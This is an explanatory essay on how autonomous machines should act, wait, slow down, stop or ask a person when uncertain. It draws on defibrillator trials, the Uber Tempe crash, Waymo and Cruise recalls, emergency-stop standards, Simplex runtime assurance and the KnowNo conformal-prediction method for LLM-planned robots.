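Moving a camera can show whether an object is real or a flat picture on a wall. Suppose a robot sees what could be a person 5 metres away or a poster of one on a wall 10 metres away. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, a real person appears to shift by about 3 degrees against the wall, while a poster doesn't shift. A second picture from the original position would add almost no information about which it is.

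For the valve robot, the best next look is the one that most reduces the expected loss. Suppose it has had one alarm, has no operator to ask and can make one of three further checks. If the first alarm was false, its cause may still be there, and the checks differ in how easily it fools them again:

| Next check | Signals a leak when there is one | Signals a leak when there is none | Probability of a leak after a signal | Expected loss |
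|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reading on the spot | 99% | 90% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Read again from the other side of the pipe | 90% | 10% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Use an infrared camera | 80% | 1% | 89% | 0.10 |

Repeating the reading doesn't help here, because even a second alarm leaves the probability below 17%. The infrared camera misses the most leaks, but it is still the best choice because whatever caused the first false alarm rarely affects it.

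Whether the robot should wait for an infrared image depends on how harmful a missed leak would be. If the gas is explosive and a missed leak is assigned a loss of 100, the robot should close the valve when the probability of a leak is above about 1%. Even if the image showed no leak, the probability would still be 2%, so the robot should close the valve without waiting for it.

Some checks are themselves risky, so the machine needs a separate rule for when to run them. Squeezing an object to test whether it is fragile, for example, may break it.

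### Defibrillators that wait longer

The strongest evidence that waiting can help comes from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms on its own, with a burst of rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. The patient may get a needless, painful shock if the device treats a harmless fast rhythm, but may die within minutes if it leaves a lethal one untreated.

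Doctors used to set implantable defibrillators to respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates. They accepted more unnecessary shocks because they believed rapid treatment was needed to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*.

A randomised trial called MADIT-RIT tested this belief in 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm and had received a defibrillator as a precaution. Moss, Schuger and colleagues published the results in 2012, after an average follow-up of 1.4 years:

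| Programming | Wait before treatment | Patients treated inappropriately | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 2.5 s at 170–199 beats a minute, 1 s at 200 or more | 105 (20%) | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500 patients) | 2.5 s at 200 or more, no treatment below 200 | 21 (4%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 60 s at 170–199, 12 s at 200–249, 2.5 s at 250 or more | 26 (5%) | 21 (4.3%) |

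Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. The results on deaths are less clear. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026), a review of wearable defibrillators, reports 55% fewer deaths with high-rate programming. But that group differed from the conventional one mainly in its higher threshold, and waited only 1.5 seconds longer at 200 beats a minute or more. The group that tested a longer wait had 44% fewer deaths after adjustment for follow-up time, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

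In *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues set out to investigate why fewer patients died, describing the cause as "incompletely evaluated". The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary of the trial, calls the results "hypothesis generating" and suggests that the pacing pulses may do harm. If so, a false trigger does far more harm than the discomfort alone, and the cost rule would favour stricter conditions for acting.

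Waiting also reduced treatment for rhythms that the device had identified correctly. About 22% of patients with conventional programming received such treatment, compared with 6% in the delayed group. The American College of Cardiology takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms end by themselves. In the shock group of an earlier trial, PainFREE Rx II, 34% of detected fast rhythms also ended by themselves while the device was charging, which typically took 3.3 seconds.

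ADVANCE III, a later randomised trial, gives better evidence on the effect of waiting alone because it compared two lengths of the same beat counter, 18 out of 24 beats and 30 out of 40. De Sensi and colleagues report that the longer count reduced treatments by 37%. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that it also reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting. Another review, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, reports that analyses combining the randomised trials found fewer deaths and no increase in fainting with longer detection.

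The same review describes rare cases of harm, in which a slow but dangerous rhythm went undetected and led to heart failure or acute liver failure. Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist whose editorial on MADIT-RIT Stuart quotes in *AHA*, advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He acknowledged that devices would then systematically miss some important rhythms, but expected patients to be better off overall. (Stuart also notes that Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.)

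Waiting works well here because many of the rhythms end without treatment, unnecessary treatment is harmful, and the device keeps monitoring and can still act if the rhythm continues. The delayed group's settings also used shorter waits for faster rhythms, which are usually more dangerous. The wait was 60 seconds for the slowest range, 12 seconds for the next and 2.5 seconds for the fastest.

### The Tempe crash

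Uber's test car in Tempe also had a built-in wait, but it made no such allowance for danger. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from the first radar detection onwards:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
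| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
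| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car had more than four seconds of readings of someone moving steadily towards its lane. But each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and treated it as new, and usually as stationary. This is like a persistence filter that resets to zero after every contradictory reading, except that the readings disagreed about what the object was, not where it was going. Her movement across the road was dangerous whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown.

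The software also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people who did. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and gave the operator a chance to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres.

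That fear was reasonable. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking, but a false trigger could cause the same kind of crash. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned movement "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but it criticizes Uber for also removing most of the other protection.

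Uber switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. In the simulation, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also found on a test track that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

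The only remaining backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, not when it began to suppress braking. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

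The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also noted that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation fails less often. Uber had switched from two operators to one about five months before the crash and rarely checked the recordings from its inward-facing cameras. The one-second wait relied on a single operator whom the car had not alerted.

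After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and made the software keep an object's movement history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence that the suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

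### How long a machine can wait

A defibrillator can wait many seconds for a moderately fast rhythm, but the car in Tempe had run out of time before its one-second wait began. The general rule is:

longest permissible wait = time left before harm − time the action needs

For a car braking for an obstacle, this becomes:

*w* = *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *r*

where *D* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *a* the deceleration and *r* the time lost before the brakes reach full force. The middle term is half the time the car takes to stop, because a car that brakes steadily covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed.

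The Uber car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and built it up over 1.4 seconds, which added about as much stopping distance as a 0.7-second delay. To stop in time, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so it could wait about 3.5 seconds before braking. It took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger, so it was already 0.9 seconds too late when the suppression began.

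This resulted from the rule itself, not just from bad luck. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require harder or more abrupt braking than the software allowed. After the one-second wait, the car would brake to that limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If the danger was real and nothing else changed, braking to the limit could not prevent the collision, because the car was now a second closer. So the car waited only when it had no time left, and a real obstacle that stayed in its path would not trigger full braking.

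When it is too late to prevent harm, a machine may still reduce it. By a rough calculation, braking 1.2 seconds before the impact under the software's original limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 30. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Slowing down can also prevent a collision when the car can't stop in time. In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the impact, but in most variations it gave the pedestrian enough time to get out of the way.

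If a person has to act, the alert must come early enough to give them time to react. If the operator in the Tempe crash needed 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, she would have needed the alert at least 2.6 seconds before the impact, even with the car braking as hard as possible. The alert came 2.4 seconds later than that.

The time available also limits how many readings a sequential test can use. If gas from a leak could ignite after 60 seconds and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the robot can wait 40 seconds. If it needs 10 seconds between readings for their errors to be independent, it can take four more. With the 90% detector and a required lead of three, 27% of cases would still be undecided.

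When time runs out, the robot should stop waiting for certainty and apply the cost rule to the probability it has. For an explosive gas, that could mean closing the valve at a probability of 2%. The probability needed to act should therefore fall towards the cost threshold as the deadline approaches. If harm builds up gradually, as with the minor leak, there is no single deadline, and the robot has to weigh the value of each new reading against the harm done while it waits.

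The time left before harm is also an estimate, often based on the same doubtful readings. In Tempe, the software mostly predicted that the object would stand still or stay in the next lane, which implied no collision. It is safer to assume the shortest time that any plausible interpretation allows. An unknown object that has been moving towards the car's lane may keep moving, so the car should plan for that until later readings rule it out.

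## Stopping, slowing and other ways of holding back

A machine that holds back is still doing something physical. A car at 40 mph, for example, covers about 18 metres every second it waits. The previous section's formula gives the longest a machine can wait. The designer still has to choose how it moves during that time and what it does when the time runs out.

### Graded responses

| Response | What it gains | When it can do harm |
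|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed or force | More time to look, and a milder collision | Fast traffic is close behind, or the hazard is as bad at low speed |
| Keep more distance | Room to stop, and tolerance for position errors | The machine moves away from one hazard and into another |
| Stop | The machine no longer moves into anything | It stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing |
| Move to a safe place, then stop | Other people can get past | The path to the safe place isn't clear |
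| Shut down | No faulty command can move the machine | Something needs power to stay upright or in place |

The responses lower in the table aren't always safer. Moving to a safe place relies more on the sensors than stopping does, because the machine has to find a clear path using the same readings that made it uncertain.

Slowing down is often the least disruptive response. Halving a car's speed cuts both its energy in a collision and its braking distance to a quarter. With firm braking on a dry road, the braking distance falls from about 23 metres at 40 mph to about 6 metres at 20 mph.

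Near people, a robot can convert doubt about positions directly into distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes a formula for this, which in simplified form is:

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *B* + *C* + *Z*

*S* is the smallest allowed distance between the person and the robot. The person approaches at speed *v*<sub>h</sub>, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, during the robot's reaction time *T*<sub>r</sub> and stopping time *T*<sub>s</sub>. The robot moves at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> until it starts braking, then covers its braking distance *B*. *C* allows for a hand that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor responds, and *Z* is the possible error in the measured positions.

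Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, with *C* at 20 centimetres and *Z* at 10. It has to keep about 1.2 metres away. If dust on the sensor raises *Z* to 40 centimetres, the arm can either keep 1.5 metres away or slow to about 0.64 metres per second and keep the original distance. The robot adjusts in proportion to the added uncertainty instead of stopping work at a threshold. This only works if the robot detects that *Z* has grown.

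### Where to come to rest

For a driverless vehicle, the last response is usually to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state defined earlier. Getting there takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires the car to first ask its driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, stopping at that rate takes 9 seconds and about 160 metres. The car must keep perceiving the road and steering until it stops.

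The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car whose right-hand camera has failed may be able to brake in its lane but can't safely cross the lane to its right to reach the shoulder. A car with working sensors and a worn-out computer fan can probably drive to the next exit. So designers need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. The simplest fallback has to work with whatever equipment is left. For a car that has lost most of its sensors, that fallback might be to brake along the last path its sensors had found clear.

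A stop that is safe for one vehicle can cause trouble for others, as when Waymo's driverless taxis stopped during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked streets.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

A fallback is useful only if it starts early enough. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a design called Simplex that makes this requirement exact. The general approach is now known as runtime assurance. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Beside it are a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. At each step:

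1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out every state the machine could be in by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from all of these states, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The states from which the simple controller can still succeed form the recoverable region. For a car whose simple controller can only brake, the car is inside the region if:

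*D* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vr*

This is the previous section's formula for a braking car, rearranged so that the permissible wait is at least zero. *D* is again the distance to the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car needs about 39 metres to stop. The monitor must act before then, because the complex controller could accelerate until the next check. With ten checks a second, this raises the figure to about 42 metres. A possible error of 2 metres in the measured distance raises it to 44. On a wet road, where the deceleration might be only 4 metres per second squared, it is about 66.

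The simple controller therefore takes over before anything has gone wrong. Under Uber's rule in Tempe, by contrast, the car classed a situation as an emergency only once its normal braking could no longer prevent a collision.

Simplex is appealing because engineers have to prove the safety of only the monitor and the simple controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-tried control rules of the 747. ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard practice (F3269) that applies runtime assurance to aircraft with complex functions.

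The proof depends on its assumptions. A monitor set up for dry tyres will switch more than 20 metres too late in the rain. A wide margin protects against such errors but also makes the simple controller take over unnecessarily. The monitor also needs a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

Simplex protects mainly against bad commands, and much less against perception errors. If the shared sensors wrongly show an empty road, *D* is very large and the monitor will approve almost any command. Unless the monitor has a sensor of its own, it is as vulnerable to confident errors as any other gate.

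### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its entire driverless fleet in 2026 because one of its cars slowed down for flood water instead of stopping. On 20 April, the car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Electrek (2026) reports that the water swept the empty car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, and that it took days to recover. Electrek also mentions another flood incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

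The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The defect, as described in the recall, is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. The sensors and the estimate had therefore worked, and the fault was in the car's response.

Slowing down was a poor compromise here because the harm from deep water depends little on speed. Suppose that stopping costs 1 unit of harm, slowing costs 0.2, and hitting the hazard at full speed costs 100. At reduced speed, a piece of debris might do 25 units of harm but floodwater still 80. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the expected losses are:

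| Option | Possible debris | Possible deep water |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | 100*p* | 100*p* |
| Slow down and carry on | 0.2 + 25*p* | 0.2 + 80*p* |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

For debris, slowing down is the best option when *p* is between about 0.3% and 3%. For deep water, slowing down is never the best option. The car should carry on when *p* is below 1% and stop when it is above 1%.

Slowing down can still be a useful first step towards stopping. On a wet road, a car needs nearly 50 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 15 from 20 mph. By slowing early, it can put off deciding whether to stop until it has a much closer view of the water ahead. It then has to decide, and should stop by default if the water still looks impassable.

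The recall report doesn't explain why the software behaved this way on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping there is more dangerous, since a driver in heavy rain may not see a stationary car in time. That would raise the figure for stopping in the table, so a stop would be justified only at a higher probability of deep water. If the figure were 5, slowing down would be the best option when that probability is between 1% and 6%, and stopping would be best above 6%. Once a car has detected a flooded lane, the chance of deep water is probably above 6%.

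As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-based controls and changes to its cars' maps, starting on the day of the incident, to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This restriction is based on forecasts and past floods, so it doesn't depend on the car recognising water. But it is also much cruder, because it keeps cars off many roads that stay dry and can't stop a car from meeting a flood that nobody expected.

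The interim remedy doesn't seem to have been enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it listed the final remedy as still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

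### Cones, closed ramps and a competing hazard

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which need different remedies.

In Phoenix, Arizona, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. A fallback for construction zones can't help in such a case, because nothing triggers it.

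On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. It didn't specify how many cars made each mistake. A car that gives priority to the wrong hazard has detected a reason to be careful, but avoiding that hazard takes it somewhere more dangerous. Software designed to keep a car away from other vehicles may even steer it into a closed lane, since that is often the emptiest lane on the road.

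Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car "sped up" when there were signs, lights and police in the distance.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This graded response is sensible because slowing down needs less evidence than leaving the freeway and reduces the harm to a worker the car might hit. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to allow more remote assistance for a car that enters one.

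The incidents came in groups because every car in the fleet runs the same software. If a row of cones misleads one car, it will probably mislead the next car that passes it in the same traffic. This is a common-cause failure, and a company that counts each car as an independent test will underestimate how much trouble a single unusual closure can cause.

### California's freeway ban

The problem continued after the June remedy. In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan describes this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so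 that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for workers or rescuers. No cones or signs mark a traffic break, and a list of planned closures won't include it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

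Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or an injury. For now, the remedy is again to avoid the situation, by keeping the cars off freeways entirely while Waymo works on a permanent fix.

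It is hard to say how dangerous the cars were. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving, most of which involves no closed lanes. Calculating an error rate from the eleven incidents would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The stronger argument for the ban is that Waymo had identified causes in June and updated every car, yet similar incidents happened again within months. This is good evidence that the company did not yet understand the failure well enough to predict when it would happen again.

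A drawback of the ban is that some trips will move to ordinary streets, which have no freeway workers but many more pedestrians and junctions.

### When a hold may end

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on 6 November.

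A machine needs evidence to end a hold as well as to begin one, and losing sight of the reason for stopping is poor evidence that the reason has gone. Suppose a car's software calculates a 95% probability that an officer wants the car to wait, and then a passing lorry blocks its view for three seconds. The lorry would hide the officer whether or not the signal had changed, so the blocked view has a likelihood ratio of 1. The officer may have waved the traffic on during those three seconds, but if officers typically hold traffic for about 30 seconds, the chance of that is only about 10%. The probability that the car still has to wait should therefore be about 86%. Software that treats "no officer visible" as "no officer" would discard the signal, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movement whenever her classification changed.

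NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for a December 2025 recall, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights were off.

A car that requires positive evidence before moving again could wait indefinitely for a signal from an officer who has left. The wait therefore needs a time limit, after which the car looks from another angle or asks a person.

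### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The fallback of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, seriously harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard, but it hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

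In its recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise attributed the second movement to the software that detects and classifies collisions. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic, as programmed, when it should have stayed still. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

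Pulling over after a collision is usually good practice, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The rule failed because it had no separate test for whether the car could move without hurting anyone. A collision is strong evidence that somebody may be close to the car or under it. If driving on with a person under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane needlessly, minimising expected harm means staying put whenever the probability that someone is there is above about 0.1%. A car that has just hit something it can't identify is unlikely to be 99.9% sure that nobody is there.

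Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. The car could have stayed where it was and requested a similar check. A remote assistant would then have had time to look through its cameras, but might also have missed the woman if the view was poor.

Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. Engineers can find it more easily by asking, for each movement the fallback makes, what would happen if the estimate that triggered it were wrong.

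A car sometimes has to move after a collision, so a rule against ever doing so would also be too simple. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing or next to a fire has to leave, and one standing on somebody's leg may have to move to free them. Deciding whether to move in such cases requires more evidence about the surroundings than Cruise's software had, and probably a person at the scene.

### Robots that can't simply switch off

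Most industrial machines have a red emergency stop button, and people reasonably expect it to make the machine safe. What the button should do depends on what holds the machine up. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Arm holding a load | Balancing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Brakes must catch the arm, and the gripper must hold without power | It falls |
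| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then power goes off | The arm can slow down smoothly before the brakes engage | It can sit or kneel first |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and power stays on | The motors keep holding the load | It keeps standing and balancing |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that it ends with the power off. ISO 10218 also allows category 2 for some protective stops, such as one triggered by a person entering the robot's area, if a safety function checks that the robot stays still.

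The problems of cutting power to a robot arm are mostly solved. Springs close the brakes on its joints and electricity holds them open, so the brakes engage when the power fails. This still takes a moment, and if a joint were free to drop for a tenth of a second, the load would fall about 5 centimetres, which matters if somebody's hand is underneath. The gripper needs its own solution, since a suction cup lets go when it loses its vacuum. ISO 10218 requires designers to make sure that a loss of power doesn't create a hazard.

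If a robot arm has pinned a person against a table, its brakes can keep them pinned. The standard therefore requires a way to move the joints without drive power, so that people nearby can push the arm off. The pedestrian in the Cruise collision was also still in danger after the car stopped.

No brake can keep a two-legged robot upright if it stops balancing. If a stiff, upright body 1.7 metres tall leans by one degree and loses power, it reaches the floor in about 1.8 seconds, and its head hits at about 7 metres per second (16 mph). Locking the joints doesn't help, because a rigid body falls too. The robot has to use its motors to reach a safe state, for example by crouching, kneeling or sitting down before the power goes off.

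An emergency stop usually removes power because the controller may have failed, but a balancing robot needs a working controller to stop safely. Simplex suits this case. The simple controller would only make the robot sit down, and the monitor would switch to it while the robot was still steady enough to do so. But a robot that is already falling, or whose motors have failed, is outside the recoverable region, and no software can prevent the fall. The remaining protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls, which is difficult if it is meant to work beside them.

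ISO 10218 was written mainly for robot arms that are bolted down or carried on a stable base. ISO has started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such rules are settled in practice, designers have to work out the safe state for each posture and task. A two-legged robot carrying a box on level ground can kneel, but on a staircase it may be safer to keep standing, with the power on, until somebody takes the box.

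## When the machine should ask a person

A driverless car can ask a remote assistant when it has stopped for something it can't identify, and the valve robot can ask its control room. The cost rule can be used to decide when asking is worthwhile, but it needs accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't provide. **Conformal prediction** avoids this problem by using past cases to measure how much confidence a model usually assigns to the right answer.

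### How KnowNo decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method, which statisticians had already developed, to robots that plan with a large language model. The paper's system, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), started this line of work. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one on it.

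The language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Comparing single letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

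The software turns these confidence figures into a decision as follows:

1. Engineers collect solved cases, which are typical scenes and instructions with the right option marked.
2. They score each case as one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model had little confidence in it.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off, *q*. For *N* cases and a tolerated error rate *ε*, it is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*) rounded up.
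4. In a new scene, the software keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 cases and a 15% error target, the cut-off is the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.72, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.28 to stay. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.31, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

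This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The chance that it is one of the 341 lowest is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it is, the right option passes the cut-off. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, whereas Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. A poor model gets a looser cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

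The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that engineers might have collected. For any one set, the actual rate is usually between about 81% and 88%. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they had, which requires a stricter cut-off. With 400 cases, that cut-off is roughly the 357th smallest score.

Tasks with several steps need another change because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each of three steps independently had a 15% chance of error, all three would be right only 61% of the time. To make the error target apply to the whole task, KnowNo scores each task by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest confidence.

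### How often KnowNo's robots asked

The main comparison was with a simpler rule that takes the model's confidence at face value. It adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total confidence reaches a chosen level. Ren and colleagues set that level so that both methods made equally good plans in simulation, then compared how often each asked for help on real robots:

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
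|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Fetching and tidying in an office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often in both tests. Across all their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that it needed 10–24% less human help than the baselines. The largest reduction came in simulation, where a robot arm had to follow vague instructions such as putting a block "next to" a bowl when the user had a particular side in mind.

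These robots still asked for help often. The food-sorting robot needed it at least once in 92% of its trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less. How often a robot asks also depends on its language model. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks (without running the robot), the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, so keeping the same share of correct plans required a looser cut-off, which led to more questions.

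The error target covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan.

The 85% target also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. The kitchen robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from tasks in which it didn't ask, 39% of its unassisted choices were wrong. The real figure may be much lower, but the target doesn't rule out 39%. Errors made without asking are also more dangerous, because nobody checks the robot's choice before it acts. When the robot does ask, a person who sees that the right option is missing from the list can stop it. Designers should therefore measure the error rate of unassisted actions separately.

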